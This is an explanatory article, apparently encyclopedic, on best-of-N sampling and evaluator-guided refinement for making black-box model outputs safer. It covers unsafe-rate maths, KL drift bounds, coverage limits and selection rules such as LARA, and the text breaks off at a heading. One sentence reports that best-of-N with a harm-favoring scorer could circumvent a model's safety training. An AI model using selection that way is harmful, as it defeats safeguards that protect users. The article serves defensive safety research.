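# Best-of-N sampling and evaluator-guided refinement for making the outputs of black-box generative models safer

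## What are best-of-N sampling and evaluator-guided refinement?

Best-of-N sampling and evaluator-guided refinement are two methods for making a generative model's outputs safer without changing the model. A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other content in response to an input called a prompt. Best-of-N sampling generates several outputs for one prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Evaluator-guided refinement checks a single output and has it rewritten until it passes the check. Both methods work at inference time, which is when someone uses the trained model.

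Both methods rely on the randomness of generative models. A language model builds its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes raw scores, called *logits*, converts them into probabilities and draws from these, so the same prompt usually produces different answers. Drawing an answer this way is called *sampling*, and the unchanged model that produces the answers is the *reference model*. The *unsafe rate*, u, is the probability that a sampled answer to a given prompt is unsafe. If u is 0.1, about one answer in ten is unsafe, so anyone who can tell safe answers from unsafe ones should usually be able to return a safe one.

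The methods appeal most to people with *black-box access* to a model, meaning they can only send prompts and receive complete answers. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to use feedback from its own customers to adapt a third party's in-car assistant.

### The safety evaluator

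Telling safe outputs from unsafe ones is the job of the *safety evaluator*. Four kinds are in use.

A **classifier** is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort outputs into categories, here "safe" and "unsafe", usually with a probability attached. Meta's Llama Guard models are examples.

A **reward model** is trained on comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training pushes the score of the preferred answer above the score of the other. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) models the probability that people prefer answer y₀ to answer y₁ as σ(r(x, y₀) − r(x, y₁)), where x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so a reward model has no natural threshold between acceptable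 and unacceptable answers, and somebody has to choose one.

A **prompted language model** ("LLM-as-a-judge") receives the output and written instructions for assessing it. This is quick to set up and easy to change. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) lists three objections: the judge is itself opaque and may have blind spots, running a large model on every output is expensive, and the judge acts only after the harmful output exists. The last objection applies to best-of-N sampling with any evaluator. It matters little for a chatbot, since the user never sees the discarded candidates, but with an agent, a system that takes actions such as sending emails or running commands, the evaluator has to check a proposed action before the agent carries it out.

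A **formal checker** is a program that tests outputs against fixed rules, which suits outputs like computer code. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) describes a selector that discards any generated program that fails to parse, import or run on a sample input. It then scores the rest with tests, static analysis (inspection of the code without running it) and three model judges. On 25 Python tasks, this selection improved a joint measure of working and secure code for all four code generators. The evidence is weak because there were so few tasks, and one generator's security gain came from a single task. Passing such checks also does not come close to proving that a program is secure, and there is usually no formal checker for questions such as whether a piece of medical advice is dangerous.

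Every evaluator makes two kinds of mistake. The *false acceptance rate*, a, is the share of unsafe outputs that it passes. The *false rejection rate*, b, is the share of safe outputs that it rejects. For example, an evaluator with a = 0.05 and b = 0.02 (illustrative and rather optimistic values) might screen 1,000 draws for a prompt with u = 0.1. It would pass 5 of the 100 unsafe outputs and reject 18 of the 900 safe ones. In total, it would pass 887 outputs and reject 113.

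### Best-of-N sampling

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Draw.** Send the prompt to the reference model N times and collect N independent candidates.
2. **Score.** Run the evaluator on every candidate. A separate scorer may also rate how helpful each one is.
3. **Select.** Return the candidate with the highest score. In *constrained best-of-N*, first discard every candidate that the safety evaluator rejects, then return the most helpful survivor.
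4. **Fall back.** If no candidate is acceptable, return a safe default, usually a refusal.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) writes the basic version as y = y_k*, where k* = arg max r(x, y_k) over k = 1, …, N. This returns whichever of the N draws has the highest score r. With N = 1, the procedure is just the reference model. A safety application also needs a fallback, because plain best-of-N always returns one of the draws, even when all of them are bad.

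An example shows why the choice of score matters. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) discusses the prompt "How do I create a strong chemical reaction at home?" and three possible answers. The scores below are invented for illustration and run from 0 to 1, where higher means safer or more helpful.

| Candidate | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Suggests mixing two household cleaners, which gives off a toxic gas | 0.05 | 0.85 |
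| B. Advises against creating chemical reactions at home | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| C. Suggests baking soda and vinegar, and a supervised lab for anything more advanced | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Best-of-3 on the helpfulness score returns A, which is dangerous. On the safety score it returns B, which is useless to someone with an innocent interest in chemistry. Constrained best-of-3 with a minimum safety score of 0.9 drops A and returns C, but only because C was in the batch. If all three draws had been like A, the best available outcome would have been the fallback.

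### Evaluator-guided refinement

Refinement spends its extra computation on improving one answer:

1. **Draft.** The reference model answers the prompt.
2. **Evaluate.** The evaluator checks the draft. If it accepts, return the draft and stop.
3. **Feed back.** Otherwise, put the draft into a new prompt together with the evaluator's verdict or a written critique.
4. **Revise.** The model writes a new version, which goes back to step 2.
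5. **Stop.** After a fixed number of rounds without acceptance, return the fallback.

If the draft is answer A from the table, the critique might be that the mixture produces a toxic gas, with a request for a non-toxic experiment instead. The revision might then look like answer C. Some systems revise the prompt and generate a new output instead of editing the rejected one.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known form of the loop. A single language model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, for at most four rounds. Each new prompt contains all earlier drafts and comments so that the model can see its previous mistakes. The algorithm returns the last version regardless of its quality. This is tolerable for polishing prose, but a safety system has to add a fallback for when the last version is still unsafe.

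Best-of-N sampling generates candidates independently, whereas in refinement each version depends on the previous ones and the evaluator's feedback. The content of that feedback therefore matters as well as its accuracy. A classifier that outputs only "unsafe" gives the reviser little information about what to change. Madaan and colleagues tested the effect of feedback content on a task of rewriting text to express the opposite sentiment. ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. On a code optimisation task the scores differed much less (27.5, 26.0 and 24.8), so the effect varies with the task.

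### How they differ from filters and from training

A plain output filter uses the same kind of evaluator but looks at one output and can only block it. With the error rates above, a filter would refuse 113 of every 1,000 requests, and in 18 of those cases the blocked answer was harmless. If the system instead draws a second output whenever the evaluator rejects the first, and the evaluator's errors on the two draws are independent, about 100 of those 113 requests get an answer. The second draw increases the number of answers but does not improve safety. The filter lets through 5 unsafe outputs per 1,000 requests, while the system with a second draw lets through between 5 and 6 because it answers more requests. Both numbers are far below the 100 unsafe outputs that the reference model would return on its own.

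Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust the weights so that the model's answers earn higher scores from a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, points out that best-of-N can use the same reward model, but only to rank finished answers. Training takes much more computation up front. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) to fine-tune a 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also object that training has to be repeated whenever safety requirements change. With selection or refinement, an operator can swap the evaluator instead.

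The drawback is that every request now requires several model calls. The reference model also remains as unsafe as before, so anyone who can bypass the evaluator still faces the original u.

### How much access each method needs

Inference-time methods can be divided into three levels by what they need from the model.

The operator sends prompts and gets only finished answers back. Schweisthal and colleagues call this sample-only access and describe it as typical of models behind an API, the interface through which outside programs use a hosted model. Best-of-N sampling, constrained best-of-N and evaluator-guided refinement all work with this access, provided that the evaluator also needs only finished answers.

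With access to **token or sequence probabilities**, the operator also learns the probability the model assigned to each token or to the whole answer. Some scoring methods need this information. One is self-certainty, which estimates an answer's quality from the model's output distribution. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a way to do best-of-N without an external reward model. A method labeled "black-box" may still use these probabilities. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh apply the label to their method, although its default scores come from the probabilities the model gives to the words YES and NO. A separate classifier or judge can supply the scores instead.

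Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights, and some guided decoding methods require its hidden states, which are the internal numbers it computes while processing text. These methods use the hidden states to intervene before the answer is complete. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes one such method, which draws several candidate continuations at each step of generation and uses a small classifier to predict from the hidden states whether the final output will be safe. It keeps the first candidate that scores above a threshold, or the highest-scoring one if none does. This is close to best-of-N sampling on short continuations, repeated throughout the answer.

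InferenceGuard, from *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), uses the deeper access. It treats writing an answer as a sequence of decisions with a limited budget for harm. The budget starts at d, and a tracker z records what is left: zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ, where cₜ is the harm score of the token at step t and γ is a discount factor that gives later harm less weight. Once z reaches zero, the answer receives a very large penalty. A small network, the critic, uses the model's hidden states and its cache of earlier computations to predict whether the finished answer will stay within budget and how good it will be. The search samples short blocks of tokens, keeps the most promising and continues from there. If every block fails, the method lowers the logits of the tokens in the failed blocks so that the next attempt differs.

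This method does not change the model's weights, but someone with only API access could not use it. Ji and colleagues report safety rates of 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which did. A version of best-of-N with the same budget rule did worse, which they attribute to its inability to use any signal before the answer is complete. Anyone working from outside the model faces this limitation. The guarantee behind "almost surely safe" in the title is that the total safety cost stays within budget. In the experiments, a learned model supplied the costs, so the guarantee does not cover harm that this model misses.

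### Where the methods came from

Best-of-N came out of work on answer quality, with little focus on safety. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Their main method was reinforcement learning, but they also used best-of-N as a simple way to compare measures of quality. When they picked summaries by ROUGE, an older measure that counts word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than when they used the reward model.

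A year later, best-of-N outperformed reinforcement learning in one setting. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser, then sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest. They called this rejection sampling, a name that still causes some confusion. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to that model's ordinary answers 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained with reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred its answers to the ordinary ones 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that making many attempts may help, and that a model that has visited more websites can assess what it found with hindsight. Around the same time, Cobbe and colleagues used a learned verifier to rank several solutions to each mathematics problem.

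Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) introduced critique and revision to safety work in *Constitutional AI*. They gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then asked it to criticise and rewrite each answer. Each round used a principle picked at random from 16. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then points out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and rewrites its answer to advise against it. The researchers ran four rounds on each of about 183,000 prompts and used the revisions as training data. The finished model did not go through these rounds when answering users.

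The results are still relevant to refinement at deployment. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while pure helpfulness scores fell. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals, and for large models, leaving out the critique made no noticeable difference. That last result seems to conflict with the finding in *Self-Refine* that specific comments matter. One possible explanation is that a capable model needs little guidance beyond the standing instruction to remove anything harmful.

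*Self-Refine* runs the loop of feedback and revision on each request, with no training. Madaan and colleagues tried it on seven tasks, none of them about safety, and report an average improvement of about 20 percentage points, but mathematics improved by 0.2 points or less. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics solutions was that everything looked good, so there was nothing to revise. The gain rose above 5 points when an external source could indicate that an answer was wrong.

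## How does picking the best of N samples change what a model outputs?

Suppose for now that the safety evaluator never makes a mistake. Best-of-N sampling then returns an unsafe output only when all N candidates are unsafe. The candidates are drawn independently, so this happens with probability u^N, where u is the probability that a single candidate is unsafe. For a prompt with u = 0.2, the probability of an unsafe output is 20% with one candidate, 4% with two, and 0.16% with four.

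The same formula gives the number of draws an operator needs to reach a target. Getting the chance of failure to at most 1% takes 3 draws if u is 0.2, 7 if it is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99. If u is 1, more draws don't help. So best-of-N works very well on prompts that the model usually answers safely anyway, but much less well on those it usually answers unsafely, where an operator needs it most.

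### Why the average unsafe rate misleads

The unsafe rate u varies by prompt, and it can be far higher for a request for a poison than for a cake recipe. Developers often report one average over many prompts, but putting that average into u^N gives a far too optimistic result.

Suppose a model has u = 0.01 on 90% of prompts and u = 0.9 on the other 10%. The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099. The table compares the failure rate calculated from this average with the true share of prompts that have no safe candidate.

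| N | Calculated from the average u | True share of prompts with no safe candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 0.98% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 0.0096% | 6.6% |
| 8 | about 1 in 100 million | 4.3% |
| 32 | practically 0 | 0.34% |

Almost all of the remaining failures come from the difficult tenth of the prompts. At N = 8, 43% of those prompts still have no safe candidate, while the easy prompts almost never fail. If u is the chance that a single sample for a prompt is unsafe, the average of u^N over prompts is never smaller than the average u raised to the power N, so an estimate based on the average u can understate the failure rate but never overstate it.

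A test that draws one output for each of 10,000 prompts measures the average unsafe rate well, but it cannot show whether that average comes from many slightly risky prompts or a few very risky ones. To find out, a tester has to draw repeatedly from the same prompt. The mix of prompts also depends on the user. Someone seeking harmful material will choose prompts from the difficult tenth, so the average over ordinary traffic barely applies to them.

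Using the same N for every prompt also wastes samples, because some prompts produce a high-scoring answer within a few samples while others need many more. *AdaBoN* (2025) therefore adapts the number of samples to each prompt, within a budget for the whole batch.

### The distribution of the selected output

Beirami and colleagues derive the probability of each output under best-of-N, whereas the u^N calculation only distinguishes safe outputs from unsafe ones.

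Line up all the outputs the model could give to a prompt from the lowest score to the highest, and assume that there are finitely many and that no two have the same score. For an output y, let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the reference model scores at most as high as y. Let F⁻(y) be the probability that one draw scores strictly lower than y. All N draws score at most as high as y with probability F(y)^N, and all N score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. Best-of-N returns y when the highest score in the batch is exactly that of y, so the second probability has to come off the first:

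P(best-of-N returns y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

A toy model from Beirami and colleagues has three outputs with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, ordered from worst to best. Suppose the worst output is dangerous, the middle one is a bland refusal and the best one is safe and useful. F is then 0.3 for the dangerous output, 0.9 for the refusal and 1 for the useful answer.

| N | Dangerous | Bland refusal | Safe and useful |
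|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 72% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 64.8% | 34.4% |
| 16 | practically 0% | 18.5% | 81.5% |

The probability of the dangerous output falls as u^N, with u = 0.3. The refusal becomes more common at first, because it scores higher than the dangerous output and the useful answer is still rare in small batches. From N = 3 onwards the refusal becomes less common, as more batches contain a useful answer. An operator who judged this system by its unsafe rate would probably stop at N = 4, when nearly two thirds of the answers are still refusals.

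Only the order of the scores matters in the formula. A scorer that rates the useful answer slightly above the refusal has the same effect as one that rates it a thousand times higher.

The formula also implies that best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it was under the reference model. Since F and F⁻ both lie between 0 and 1, F^N − F⁻^N is at most N × (F − F⁻), and F − F⁻ is the probability of y under the reference model. In the toy model, the useful answer becomes 3.4 times as likely at N = 4 and about 8 times at N = 16.

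### How far the outputs drift from the reference model

Researchers usually summarise the change in the whole distribution with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. To compute it, they divide the probability of each output that best-of-N returns by its probability under the reference model, then average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is 0 if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and a divergence of 1 nat means the returned outputs have become, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times as likely as before.

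For years, many papers used a simple formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

One can derive the formula by imagining a model with a huge number of possible outputs, each very improbable. If the outputs are ranked on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the rank r of a random draw is roughly uniform between 0 and 1. Selecting the best of N draws makes an output at rank r about N × r^(N−1) times as likely. The logarithm of this ratio is log N + (N − 1) log r. For the best of N draws, log r averages −1/N, so the logarithm of the ratio averages log N − (N − 1)/N.

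Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-N returns the worse one with probability 1/2^N. As N grows, the better output's probability rises from 50% toward 100%, so it can at most double, and the KL divergence stays below log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and grows without limit as N increases.

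The bound is close to the true value when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in one batch, as is typical with long texts. For short factual questions, it can be far off. When Beirami and colleagues tested it on Google's Gemma 9B model with prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", it was already loose at around 20 draws.

They also show that the *win rate*, the probability that the output of best-of-N scores higher than a fresh draw from the reference model, with ties counting as half, is at most N/(N + 1). If we draw N + 1 outputs, give N to best-of-N and keep one as the opponent, each output is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-N wins N times out of N + 1 unless there are ties. Ties are common in the two-output example, where the win rate never exceeds 75%.

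| N | Upper bound on KL divergence (nats) | Upper bound on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

When the same scorer is used to select outputs and to judge which output wins, the win rate is high partly because the outputs were selected for their scores. In *WebGPT*, the win rate of best-of-64 could be as high as 98.5% by the reward model's scores, but it was 68% with human judges.

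Best-of-N nevertheless improves outputs a lot for how far it drifts from the reference model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) compared it with training methods such as RLHF by treating them all as *tiltings* of the reference model, which reweight the outputs the model already produces. Within this class, best-of-N is essentially optimal, but only in the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* derives further KL bounds for a softened version of the method and stresses that the benefit depends critically on the quality of the scoring model.

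An operator can also keep drawing until an output reaches a threshold score and return that output. Beirami and colleagues call this "rewind-and-repeat". It gives a lower win rate than best-of-N for the same drift, but they find it more effective at raising scores for a given amount of computation. Its drift is also easier to estimate with only black-box access. Their estimator for best-of-N needs the probability that the reference model gave to the selected output, which an API may not reveal, while rewind-and-repeat only requires counting draws. If the accepted output was draw number M, the operator computes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or 0 if the first draw was accepted. The average of this sum over many runs is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence.

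### Why small drift is supposed to be good

A score measures only some of the things people want from a model. A safety score, for example, doesn't measure whether an answer is grammatical, follows the requested format or gets its arithmetic right. If the reference model was already quite likely to produce the selected outputs, these other qualities should stay roughly the same. This is why Beirami and colleagues, like others in the field, take a small KL divergence to mean that the model has largely kept its capabilities. Schweisthal and colleagues note that with a large N, selection concentrates on high-scoring responses that had low probability under the reference model. The model's past performance is then a poorer guide to what users will see.

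The argument is reasonable, but the KL bounds give it limited support. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. This permits a change of up to 56 percentage points at 0.64 nats (the bound for N = 4) and up to 96 at 1.84 nats (the bound for N = 16), which is almost no guarantee. For rare failures, it is much more useful to know that best-of-N can make any event at most N times as likely. If the reference model produces a garbled answer once in 10,000 draws, best-of-16 does so at most 16 times in 10,000, however the scorer ranks answers.

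Neither limit makes the outputs safe. The KL bound depends only on N, so it applies equally to a scorer that ranks the most dangerous output first. Beirami and colleagues warn that someone could use best-of-N with a score that favors harmful outputs to get around a model's safety training. They also suggest that the bound could help compliance teams ensure that a deployed system stays close to "a safe reference policy". This works only if the reference model is safe, because a system that stays close to an unsafe model can retain its unsafe behavior.

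If a prompt often leads the reference model to produce unsafe outputs, a system has to drift far from that model to be safe every time. Rewind-and-repeat with a perfect safety evaluator returns ordinary draws from the reference model with the unsafe ones removed. Its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/(1 − u)), where u is the probability that the reference model's output is unsafe. No method that always returns a safe output of the model can drift less than this. The minimum is 0.22 nats when u = 0.2, 2.3 nats when u = 0.9 and 4.6 nats when u = 0.99. Low drift on a prompt with high u therefore means that the system can still return unsafe outputs. Best-of-4, for example, never drifts by more than 0.64 nats, so it cannot return a safe output every time when u = 0.9.

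For the prompt with u = 0.2, by contrast, best-of-16 may drift by up to 1.84 nats, although 0.22 would be enough for safety. The rest of the drift comes from choosing among safe outputs, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what the score rewards.

### What selection cannot reach

Selection can only return outputs that the reference model produces. *Coverage* is the total probability the model assigns to the outputs we want to select. It is 1 − u if any safe output is acceptable, but it can be much smaller if the output must also be useful. In the toy model above, this added requirement reduces coverage from 70% to 10%.

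*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) expresses the limit of best-of-N sampling as a formula. If a single draw is good with probability σ, at least one of N draws is good with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^N. With σ = 0.01, a batch of 64 contains a good answer only 47% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 299 draws. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 draws with σ = 0.001 and about 30,000 with σ = 0.0001.

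This is the basis of their claim that weaker models need exponentially more samples. They tested it on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, by finding the smallest N at which the batch contained a response that a judge classifier considered safe. They then grouped the requests by this N and looked at the log probability that the model had given to its good responses. Requests with lower log probabilities needed more samples. The growth is exponential in the log probability, but in terms of σ itself, the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/σ. For a safety application, σ should be the total probability of all safe answers, since any of them will do. This total may be quite high, even though any particular long answer has a minute probability, even from a very safe model.

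Yuan and colleagues also report how often the selected answer to an AdvBench request was harmful when a reward model chose among the candidates:

| Model | No selection | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 base, 1B parameters | 65.96% | 49.23% | 43.65% | 43.85% |
| Llama 3.2 base, 3B | 50.77% | 32.12% | 28.27% | 28.27% |
| Llama 3 base, 8B | 14.42% | 11.73% | 8.65% | 8.85% |
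| Llama 3.2 Instruct, 1B | 0.77% | 0.38% | 0.96% | 0.77% |

If every request had the same 66% chance of an unsafe output and the evaluator were perfect, best-of-8 would lower the smallest base model's unsafe rate to 3.6%. The measured rate is 49%, and going from 32 to 64 samples did not lower the rate for any of the base models. One likely reason is that some prompts lead to unsafe outputs more often than others. The other is that the reward model sometimes scored a harmful answer above a safe one, since the average reward kept rising from 32 to 64 samples while the harmful rate did not fall. The rates alone do not show how much each contributed.

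The Instruct model in the last row is as small as the weakest base model, but it gave harmful answers to under 1% of the requests even without selection. Its four rates represent two to five harmful answers out of 520, so the differences between them are probably noise. For safety, coverage therefore depends heavily on how developers trained the model, and size is at best a rough guide to it.

Work on other tasks shows a similar pattern. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* cites a finding by Brown and colleagues that the share of problems solved by at least one sample grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each doubling adds about the same amount. This slow growth is expected if success rates vary widely between problems. If all problems were equally hard, the unsolved share would shrink much faster. The survey adds that extra samples help only if the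 candidates are sufficiently diverse. If an operator turns down the model's randomness until it gives nearly the same answer every time, a larger batch helps little.

Coverage becomes even more important when the evaluator can err, which is the case that *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* analyses.

### Changing the candidates

When good outputs are too rare, the alternative to drawing more candidates is to draw better ones. Yuan and colleagues propose a method called Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), which moves a draft towards a higher score instead of waiting for a good one to turn up. It starts with the logits of an answer from the reference model and treats them as continuous numbers that it can adjust a little at a time. At each step it calculates which small change would most increase

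log π_ref(y | x) + α r(x, y)

where π_ref is the probability under the reference model, r is the reward and α sets how much the reward counts. It takes a step in that direction, adds some random noise, and after a fixed number of steps turns the result back into text. Because SEA adjusts all the tokens together, it can also change a harmful opening that would otherwise lead the model to continue in the same way.

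SEA reportedly improved on the next-best method on AdvBench by up to 77.51% in relative terms. Part of that advantage comes from signals that best-of-N doesn't use. SEA needs logits and gradients, and someone with black-box access has neither. Gradients show how a small change in a model's input would alter its result. Two older methods that apply the reward during generation, one token or one chunk at a time, also did much better than best-of-64 on the smallest base model, with harmful rates of about 26% and 25% against 44%. The claim that SEA is free of the base model's limitations is too strong, because SEA starts from one of that model's answers and the first term in its objective still penalises text to which the model assigns low probability.

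*Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) changes the candidates by changing the prompt, which requires only black-box access and a collection of good examples. Its method, BoBN, retrieves high-reward responses relevant to the new request and has the reference model rewrite them to match the task's format and style. BoBN then adds the rewritten examples to the prompt, and the model generates N candidates from it. Language models tend to imitate examples in their prompt, an ability called *in-context learning*, so each candidate is more likely to be a good answer.

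A modest shift can have a large effect because u is raised to the power N. If the examples lowered a prompt's unsafe rate from 0.9 to 0.5 (an invented figure), the chance that all of 8 candidates are unsafe would fall from 43% to 0.4%. Lei and colleagues tested BoBN with several models on mathematics problems and a safety benchmark, SORRY-Bench. They report better results at the same N and the same results at a smaller N, and they analyze mathematically how the examples shift the output distribution.

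How much BoBN helps presumably depends on whether the collection contains anything close to the request. Unusual dangerous requests may have the highest unsafe rate and also be the ones for which retrieval finds the least. With examples in the prompt, the drift bound log N − (N − 1)/N applies to the distance from the model with that prompt, and does not include any distance the examples themselves put between that model and the original.

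## How should a selection rule weigh safety against helpfulness?

Even a batch of good candidates needs a rule for choosing one, and the usual rules can pick different answers from the same batch. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and the reference model gives the four answers below. The scores are invented, and risk is the evaluator's estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe.

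| Candidate | Helpfulness | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A. Declines to give medical advice | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| B. Warns that some combinations are risky and suggests asking a pharmacist | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| C. Names the tablets that interact with ibuprofen, suggests an alternative and lists warning signs | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| D. Says yes, and to take as much as the pain requires | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Four common rules give four different results:

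| Rule | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest safety score | none | A |
| Filter, then rank by helpfulness | risk of at most 0.10 | B |
| Weighted sum: helpfulness − λ × risk | λ = 1 | C |
| Risk budget: the most helpful lottery over the candidates | average risk of at most 0.10 | C 55% of the time, B 45% |

Choosing the candidate with the highest safety score tends to produce refusals. A refusal contains almost nothing that could harm anyone, so if the batch includes one, this rule will usually select it. If the model declines a harmless question 10% of the time, a batch of 16 contains at least one refusal 81% of the time. Drawing more candidates therefore makes the rule less helpful.

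Filtering and then ranking is constrained best-of-N. It ignores how far a candidate is from the threshold, so it rejects C at 0.15 just as it rejects D at 0.70. If the operator raised the threshold to 0.15, the rule would return C instead of B.

The weighted sum uses the whole risk score, and λ sets how heavily risk counts against helpfulness. The rule returns D if λ is below about 0.18, C up to about 2.7, B up to 15, and the refusal above that. Helpfulness and risk have no common unit, so an operator can't determine the right λ from the scores alone.

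The risk budget sets a limit on average risk instead of a penalty for it. Returning C 55% of the time and B otherwise gives an average risk of 0.10 and an average helpfulness of 0.66, compared with a helpfulness of 0.50 for always returning B.

The choice of rule matters more when the batch is poor. If it contains only A and D, the filter returns the refusal. The weighted sum with λ = 1 returns the dangerous answer, because it scores 0.20 and the refusal scores 0.04. The risk budget returns the dangerous answer 13% of the time. Of the four rules, only the filter limits the risk score of the answer the user receives.

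### Calculating the price of risk

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate λ instead of guessing it. Their method, LARA, uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a separate cost model c for harmfulness. It returns the candidate with the highest r − λc, with λ chosen to keep the average cost below a limit τ. The starting point is this problem:

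maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Here π is the distribution of returned answers, and β sets how strongly the KL term discourages drift from the reference model. The Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimising under a limit, turns the limit into a penalty of λ per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the best π multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp((r − λc)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting this π leaves a function of λ alone:

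g(λ) = β E_x[log E_y[exp((r − λc)/β)]] + λτ

The inner average is over answers from the reference model. The slope of g is τ minus the average cost at that λ. If the average cost is above the limit τ, the slope is negative and the minimum lies at a higher λ. At the minimum, the average cost equals τ, unless the limit is so loose that λ = 0 already satisfies it. Because g is convex (it curves upwards and has no false minima), a binary search finds the right λ quickly. In the ibuprofen example, ignoring the KL term, the λ for τ = 0.10 is about 2.73, at which B and C have equal weighted scores.

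To estimate λ, Chittepu and colleagues drew 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human judgments of helpfulness and harm. This requires only finished answers and the operator's own scorers, so it works with black-box access. To guard against real prompts that differ from the calibration prompts, they also recomputed λ on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used the 97.5th percentile as a cautious value. But resampling the same 2,000 prompts only measures the noise from having a limited set. If harmful requests are more common among real users than in the calibration set, the average harm score can still exceed the limit.

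The calculation is exact for the reweighted distribution, which best-of-N only approximates, so whether best-of-N respects the limit is an empirical question. In their test with best-of-20 on Llama 3.2 3B, it did at every limit that was achievable:

| Limit on average cost (τ) | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
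| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

Further gains in safety soon require a much larger λ, the weight on safety. A λ of about 0.6 lowered the average cost by 0.63 from its starting value, but lowering it by another 0.39 required a λ of 17, at which the rule almost ignores helpfulness. Selection cannot reach an average cost of −5 because the model does not produce responses with a low enough cost.

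The cost limit τ has no fixed meaning. Chittepu and colleagues set it to −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen 2.5 3B because the two models started from different average costs. An operator who wants to enforce an actual standard of safety would have to read answers with costs near −4 to work out what that score means.

They then compared LARA with other methods on 1,024 test prompts, scoring the responses with separate, publicly available reward and cost models. With λ = 0, best-of-20 gave very harmful responses. With λ = 2, it lost helpfulness for little extra safety. The calibrated value of 0.6 gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety among the inference-time methods. It was also more helpful than SafeDPO, a training method, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which trains the model with reinforcement learning under a similar cost limit, did better than all of them.

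When GPT-4o-mini judged the same responses, changing λ made almost no difference to best-of-20. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which seems to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as a single quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. This is plausible, but GPT-4o-mini could detect at least some improvements in safety, since its harmlessness ratings rose steadily with λ in CD-Q, a method that steers the choice of each token. The change in best-of-20 may have been too small for an outside judge to detect, or may have been specific to the family of scorers used.

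### A limit on the average is not a limit on each prompt

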